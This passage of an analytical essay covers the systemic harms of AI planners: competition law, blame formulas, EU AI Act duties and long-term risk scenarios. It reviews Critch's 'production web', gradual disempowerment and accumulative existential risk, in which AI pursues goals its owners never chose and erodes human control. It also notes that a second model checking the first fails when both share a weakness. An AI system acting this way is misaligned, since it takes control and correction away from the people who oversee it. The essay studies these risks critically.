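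The operator needs some data for this, but not the carrier's customer list. Each site could tell the operator how much power it wants in each quarter of an hour and the latest time it can finish, and receive a limit in return. A rival that saw these requests could still work out how many vans the carrier sends out and when, so the network company should keep the requests confidential.

Competition law limits how rivals can cooperate. EU law prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and companies can break it by exchanging information about future prices or customers, even without a written contract. Two carriers could halve the number of vans in a district by taking alternate streets, but they would also be dividing up the market. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors include a chapter on sustainability agreements, but an environmental benefit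 doesn't automatically make an agreement legal.

A city could avoid most of this problem by running the loading bays itself and letting any carrier book a slot on the same terms. The carriers would share the kerb without discussing prices or customers. If a software vendor plans routes for all of them, it needs to keep their data more strictly separate, because pooling it could coordinate prices as well as traffic.

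### Dividing the blame

When several systems cause harm together, it can be hard to decide who is responsible. The usual test is whether the harm would have happened without a particular party. Suppose a substation can carry 1,000 kilowatts, and the neighbours use 620 while two depots use 300 each, for a total of 1,220. With only one depot, the load would have been 920, so by this test each depot caused the entire overload.

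With a third depot of the same size, the total is 1,520. Removing any one of the three still leaves 1,220, so by the same test, none of them caused the overload.

Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, propose a formula for a similar problem with robots. Each of their warehouse robots does its job well, but several carrying large shelves can together block a corridor that people need. A central monitor estimates the harm and compares it with the least harm possible if one robot had carried something else. Leaving out a tiny constant, robot *i*'s score is

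$$b_i=\tfrac12\left(R^*+R-R_i^{\min}\right)$$

where *R* is the actual harm, *R*<sup>∗</sup> the worst possible harm, and *R<sub>i</sub>*<sup>min</sup> the least harm that robot *i* could have achieved alone. Each robot then receives a share of the penalty in proportion to its score and recalculates its plan. Rustagi and Saisubramanian tested the method in simulation and with real robots, and report that changing the behaviour of only some of them was enough to reduce the side effects.

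The formula would be harder to defend between companies. Suppose an overload costs €600, the worst possible one costs €1,000, and depot A could have prevented all the damage and depot B none of it. A's score is 800 and B's is 500, so B pays €231. A court would probably want a better reason to charge B. The problem hardly matters in a warehouse, because the same company owns all the robots and only wants the corridor clear.

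The network company can avoid arguments over whose demand tripped the breaker by setting limits before anyone connects. It then has to show only that a depot drew more than its limit.

### Who has to assess these effects now

The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. These include AI that serves as a safety component in managing road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A machine-learning system that protects a substation from overload could qualify. The carrier's route planner probably doesn't, because it manages a fleet rather than road traffic.

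Conventional programs may fall outside the Act. It covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and its recitals exclude those that only carry out rules written by people. A charging timer could therefore create a midnight peak in electricity demand and fall outside the Act, while a learned forecast with a much smaller effect might be covered.

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in The National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on 27 July moved the start to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as electricity supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws.

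Kunkel and colleagues criticise the Act for not covering the environmental harm caused by applying AI. Their criticism is largely right about assessment before deployment, because the risk management the Act requires concerns health, safety and fundamental rights. The Act also requires some organisations to assess how high-risk AI affects fundamental rights, but exempts the critical infrastructure category.

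The Act's definition of a serious incident does include serious harm to property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider of a high-risk system must report such an incident once it establishes a causal link with the AI, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The normal deadline is 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, or two days if critical infrastructure is affected. This reporting rule could work for a learned controller that cuts off a district's water, but it is much less suited to a planner that makes 400 buses a minute late every day, because no single delay is serious and the software hasn't malfunctioned.

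International standards can help a company carry out an assessment, but they are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, gives guidance on assessing how an AI system may affect individuals, groups and society. The ITU's L.1480, discussed earlier, covers greenhouse gas emissions. Neither standard sets a limit on how much harm is acceptable.

Other laws cover parts of the problem. In the EU, a large warehouse may need an environmental impact assessment before construction, but that law applies to physical projects, not to software that later doubles the number of lorries there. The council can restrict the lorries but may have no right to see the planner's settings. An AI regulator might be able to demand those settings, but it isn't responsible for bus timetables. American grid regulation had a similar gap, since NERC's alert about data centres disconnecting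 didn't apply directly to them.

To close part of the gap, Kunkel and colleagues want AI companies to report downstream emissions, meaning those that arise when customers use their products. A software company would then have to report the effect of its drilling software on oil production, and might turn down the contract to avoid embarrassment. It would still need a defensible estimate of how much of the oil would not have been produced without the software.

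### The case for compulsory assessment

Schön and colleagues want systemic risk assessments before large-scale deployment, and also as a condition for releasing AI models or greatly expanding their infrastructure. Each assessment would follow a standard method, cover life-cycle impacts and include a proportionality test that weighs the social benefits against the harm to the environment and to justice. They also want independent verification to replace companies' own reports.

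The case for requiring an assessment is strongest where the people who would benefit from it can't commission one. The carrier has little reason to pay for a study of late buses, and the passengers have neither the carrier's data nor a contract with it. An assessment is also more useful before the carrier signs a ten-year warehouse lease than afterwards.

The cost of a study is a serious objection for small companies. If a study costs €20,000 and a better route plan saves €200 a day, the study uses up the first 100 days of savings. But exempting small companies would create another problem, because 500 small carriers using the same planner can crowd the same road. It would make more sense for the vendor to assess the software once, at the scale of all its customers, and for each depot to check only local limits such as substation capacity.

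Critics can also point out that nobody can reliably trace systemic harm to one system. This is a better argument against fines than against assessment, since an assessor can predict that a substation will overload without deciding whose fault it would be. But it weakens the proportionality test. If plausible estimates of rebound imply anything from a useful saving to a small increase in fuel use, a regulator could use them to justify either approving or rejecting the planner. The evidence that Schön and colleagues collected also cannot show that compulsory assessments would prevent such harm.

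Delay can also do harm. If a planner would really save 35 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, waiting a year forgoes that saving, and delaying software that prevents power cuts could be far more harmful. A regulator could let operators start on a small scale while the assessment continues, with agreed limits and a tested way to switch back. It would have to require new approval for each large increase in use, because a planner that is harmless when it handles 5% of the traffic may be harmful at 50%.

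## Judging whether many local effects could add up to a long-term risk

A regulator that assesses each AI planner separately could approve them all and still miss a harm that builds up across them. Suppose 1,000 companies pump from the same aquifer, using software that minimises cost and ignores groundwater. Each pumps 0.1% of the water that rain returns to the aquifer each year, so each assessment shows a negligible effect. If every company then doubles its pumping, each still takes only 0.2%, but together they take twice what rain returns. Wells start to run dry, even though all the software is working as designed.

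Some researchers think that something similar could happen across a whole economy and end in an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. In general form, the argument has four premises:

- AI systems make a growing share of decisions.
- Each system leaves some costs out.
- Those costs fall on resources that everyone shares.
- People correct the damage more slowly than it grows.

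### The production web

The AI researcher Andrew Critch told an influential version of this risk as a story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Companies buy "management assistant" software, which works so well that managers let it run their staff. Firms that automate less fall behind. Eventually, automated companies in materials, property, construction and utilities trade mainly with one another and with factories whose robots can build almost anything. Critch calls this group a production web, because it can keep operating without input from outside companies.

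People enjoy cheap goods for years, while regulators struggle to follow the deals. By the time everyone agrees that the companies no longer serve human interests, people depend on them too much to stop them. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which the machines can do without, gradually run out.

Critch retells the story with different details. Software replaces engineers before managers in one version, and banks automate to keep up in another. The ending stays the same because competition to produce drives events in every version. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and she catches up. Similarly, fixing or shutting down one company's AI might not change the outcome.

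In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) add freight and logistics to the web of automated companies, and climate damage to the outcome. In their account, AI helps its users at first, but competition then leads institutions to hand over control and to prefer dealing with other fast, automated firms. People can't agree on when or how much to slow down. Once the companies supply and buy from each other, they have no commercial reason to protect anyone else. Critch and Russell call this "diffusion of responsibility" and treat it separately from pollution that a company's leaders knowingly allow for profit.

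Both accounts are fiction, written to show a possible mechanism. They also rely partly on faulty AI. The companies' real objectives are opaque networks of parameters, so the software may be pursuing goals that its owners never chose. An automated manager that served its shareholders well should warn them long before the water ran out. A version of the story without faulty AI would have to explain why the owners carried on despite the warning. Perhaps every board wants the whole industry to slow down, but none is willing to go first.

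### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because of voting and consumer choice, but more because they depend on people. Companies need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. Labour's share of US economic output has stayed at about 60% for over a century. If AI does most of the work, money will stop flowing mainly to workers, and institutions can prosper without them. States that live on oil revenue already show a weaker form of this, because they depend less on their citizens and can ignore them more easily.

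In this account, AI systems affect people's access to natural resources mainly through prices. They could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, making necessities unaffordable even while the economy grew. In a milder version, people stay prosperous but lose their influence over what the economy produces.

Pollution plays little part in Kulveit and colleagues' main argument. However, they quote a 2024 essay in which Critch gives a further 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to extinction, through pollution, resource depletion, armed conflict or all three. He presents the figure as his own belief, so it deserves less weight than a measured or modelled probability.

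*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) shows this process as a flowchart in which people lose their jobs to AI and can no longer afford basic needs. It concludes that much of the protection would have to come later in the process, for example by ensuring that people without work can still meet those needs.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two hypotheses about how AI could cause a catastrophe. Under the decisive hypothesis, the cause is an abrupt event, such as a superintelligent system taking control. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Kasirzadeh compares this to the build-up of greenhouse gases, where each emission seems minor.

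The comparison is about how harm builds up, not about AI's own emissions. Her illustrative scenario, set in 2040, combines manipulation, security threats, surveillance and loss of trust, economic instability, and violations of rights. Environmental damage isn't one of its main components, although she lists AI's energy consumption among its social risks. Infrastructure has a larger role, with software optimising the cities' use of resources and networks of hijacked household devices attacking power grids.

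### Are people handing over decisions?

People have begun to delegate decisions to AI. Kulveit and colleagues cite product recommendation, trading and logistics, but say that people still guide most economic activity. The claim that competition will extend delegation to nearly everything is a projection.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) similarly predicts that once software can allocate resources quickly, public institutions will treat human judgement as an expensive bottleneck and remove it. The incentive is plausible, but people don't always follow such incentives. In the Californian trial described earlier, most households turned down managed charging even when the researchers offered to pay them. Companies are under more pressure than households to be efficient, because they can lose customers if they aren't.

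Relying on AI is also different from losing control to it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how people use language models in practice, points out that deferring to a model isn't a problem in itself, but becomes one if, for example, the model distorts the user's picture of reality. By the same reasoning, a depot manager who accepts the planner's routes but could explain and refuse them has delegated some work, whereas one who no longer knows why the vans take those routes has lost some control.

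### Which costs add up

An assessment of long-term risk should measure the harm that software adds compared with the people it replaced. Optimisers leave costs out, as the carrier's planner did with the school gate, but a human dispatcher might have sent the same vans past the same school. Kulveit and colleagues argue only that AI may follow harmful incentives more effectively than people do.

Whether local effects build up depends on what they affect. Traffic jams clear within hours, but carbon dioxide accumulates in the air, and a drained aquifer can take decades to refill. The case for a long-term risk is therefore much stronger for climate, groundwater and soil than for congestion or noise.

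Environmental harm has sometimes grown faster than companies could reduce it. Schön and colleagues, who count this kind of spreading harm as a systemic risk, report that Google's emissions were 51% higher in 2024 than in 2019, despite efficiency gains and more renewable power. This figure is one company's total, so it is little help in judging the effects of decisions that AI makes for others.

Lasting damage can also be far less severe than collapse. For example, a fishery can die out permanently without endangering humanity. Kasirzadeh's hypothesis requires society to have a threshold beyond which it can't recover, and Kasirzadeh leaves evaluating such thresholds to other work.

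### Correction against growth

Suppose a harm doubles every τ years, and a shared resource can withstand *R* times the present level. The time left to notice the harm, agree on a remedy and enforce it is

$$t=\tau\log_2 R$$

If a resource can withstand ten times the present harm, the harm will reach that limit in about 33 years when it doubles every ten years, but in less than seven when it doubles every two.

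People have corrected both fast and slow harms. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms from several companies wiped over $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes, and people later reversed the damage. Lead in food does harm too slowly to notice at a single meal, but regulation now controls it. Critch and Russell, who describe both cases, warn that people might not be able to reverse a future crash caused by more powerful AI, and note that oil and tobacco companies have held off regulation for long periods. In Virginia, the electricity demand that data centres dropped in a single event more than doubled between 2024 and 2026, before mandatory rules took effect.

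This record is a good reason to expect people to respond, though often late. It doesn't prove that they always will, because it can't include slow harms that nobody has noticed.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. include feedback that makes matters worse but omit feedback that counteracts it. On the carrier's map, this would mean drawing the reinforcing loops but not the balancing ones, such as residents persuading the council to restrict night lorries. Jedlička expects people to interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight over it, so trends could branch or reverse.

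Jedlička identifies a real weakness but overstates it. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries, and citizens in her account do resist surveillance, although governments respond with more of it. Kulveit and colleagues also discuss resistance, arguing that companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on influencing laws and public opinion, which makes opposition harder. Conflict also doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Jedlička himself thinks that the social reaction to the expected arrival of advanced AI could be among the most serious disruptions.

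### Prices, rules and rivals

Economists would expect scarcity to slow the damage. As water runs short, its price rises and cost-minimising software uses less of it. This works only where users pay for the water they take, and many people who pump groundwater don't.

Even a correct price may not protect people. Suppose a household earns €3,000 a month and spends €500 on food and heating. If automated companies bid up the price of land and energy until the same food and heating cost €3,500, the higher prices would conserve land and energy, but the household couldn't afford to eat and heat its home. It would be safe if it received enough income from shares in the companies or from benefits. Kulveit and colleagues accept that redistribution could keep people comfortable, but warn that citizens would then rely on a state that no longer needed them.

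Regulation is the obvious remedy for harms that prices don't reflect, but companies and countries can gain by avoiding it. In one of Critch's scenarios, countries with looser rules attract the automated companies and boom, while stricter countries either relax their rules or decline. Kulveit and colleagues also expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more valuable a banned activity is, the stronger the incentive to get around the ban.

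Critch and Russell want one or more institutions to monitor how computing and communications systems interact worldwide, looking for harmful patterns that no single company causes. Companies might have to report their use of computing much as they now report their use of money or controlled substances. An auditor might learn from such reports how fast automation was spreading, but would also need meter readings from wells to learn that water was running low.

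Competing optimisers can also restrain one another. An insurer's software might set a higher premium for a warehouse on sinking land. But companies compete on what customers pay for, and no customer pays to reduce the costs these systems leave out.

How quickly competition removes careful companies depends on how much avoiding harm costs them. Suppose two carriers start at the same size and earn 10% a year on their capital. One reinvests all its profit, while the other spends 5% of its profit on avoiding harm and reinvests the rest, so it grows by 9.5% a year. After 50 years, the careful carrier is only about 20% smaller than its rival. But if profit margins are 3% and avoiding harm raises costs by 5%, the careful carrier loses money on every parcel and may close within a few years. The production web is therefore more plausible in industries with thin margins, such as haulage, unless a rule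 imposes the same cost on every firm.

### Whether people can still say no

People can refuse to let a system continue, but refusing does more harm as they come to depend on it. Critch and Russell compare this dependence to that of ants that feed on acacia trees until they can no longer digest anything else. Even in the best case they describe, shutting down the production web brings decades of economic dislocation and possibly famine.

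Skills can disappear before the software is ready to replace them, because people stop training for work that they expect AI to take over. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment". The carrier could check whether it can still work without the planner by having staff plan one day's rounds by hand every few months. If nobody at the depot can do it, the manager has the authority to switch off the planner but can't use it in practice.

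### When everyone uses the same model

Suppose 1,000 depots use planners that each make a serious mistake on one day in a hundred. If the mistakes are independent, about ten depots are disrupted on a typical day, and rarely more than 20. If all the planners share the same model and weakness, there may be no disruption for 99 days, and then all 1,000 depots are disrupted at once. The average number of disruptions is the same, but in the second case competing depots can't step in to deliver urgent goods such as medicines.

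Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* adds that such failures are hard to spot. When every AI agent reaches the same wrong conclusion with high confidence, a person monitoring them sees agreement. A second language model checking the first may not help if the two share a weakness.

An analyst can measure this. If two systems are each wrong in a share *p* of cases, and their errors have correlation ρ, they are both wrong in a share

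$$p^2+\rho\,p(1-p)$$

With *p* at 5%, a planner and an independent checker are both wrong in one case out of 400. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong in about one case out of 38. The analyst could test both systems on the same set of unusual days, such as days with floods or strikes, and count how often they fail on the same ones. Two vendors may have built their products on the same model, so different brand names aren't evidence of independence.

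### What evidence would help

Much of the argument rests on projections from smaller things that people have seen:

| Part of the argument | Observed | Projected |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation | Algorithms make some choices in trading, logistics and recommendation | AI makes most important decisions without review |
| Shared costs | Some companies' emissions have grown despite efficiency gains | Automated companies exhaust the resources people need to live |
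| Dependence | States with oil revenue rely less on their citizens | States funded by AI profits neglect their citizens |
| Correction | People reversed the 2010 crash and regulated lead in food | People can't agree on a remedy in time |
| Common design | Data centres with similar settings disconnected together | Systems built on one model fail together across many industries |

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI and the amount of money AI spends unsupervised, to show how much decision-making has escaped review. They don't report values for either measure. Anyone who collects the figures should check that people who approve AI decisions actually examine them. A manager who approves 2,000 plans in an eight-hour shift has about 14 seconds for each. The company could include some deliberately bad plans and count how many the manager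 rejects.

Estimating how quickly harms are corrected requires a history of each one, including when it began, when somebody noticed it, when a remedy took effect and how much the activity grew in between. If a remedy takes eight years and use doubles every two, the activity grows 16-fold before the remedy arrives. If use doubles every ten years, it grows only about 1.7-fold. The histories should include harms that remain uncorrected, because leaving them out would make correction look faster than it is.
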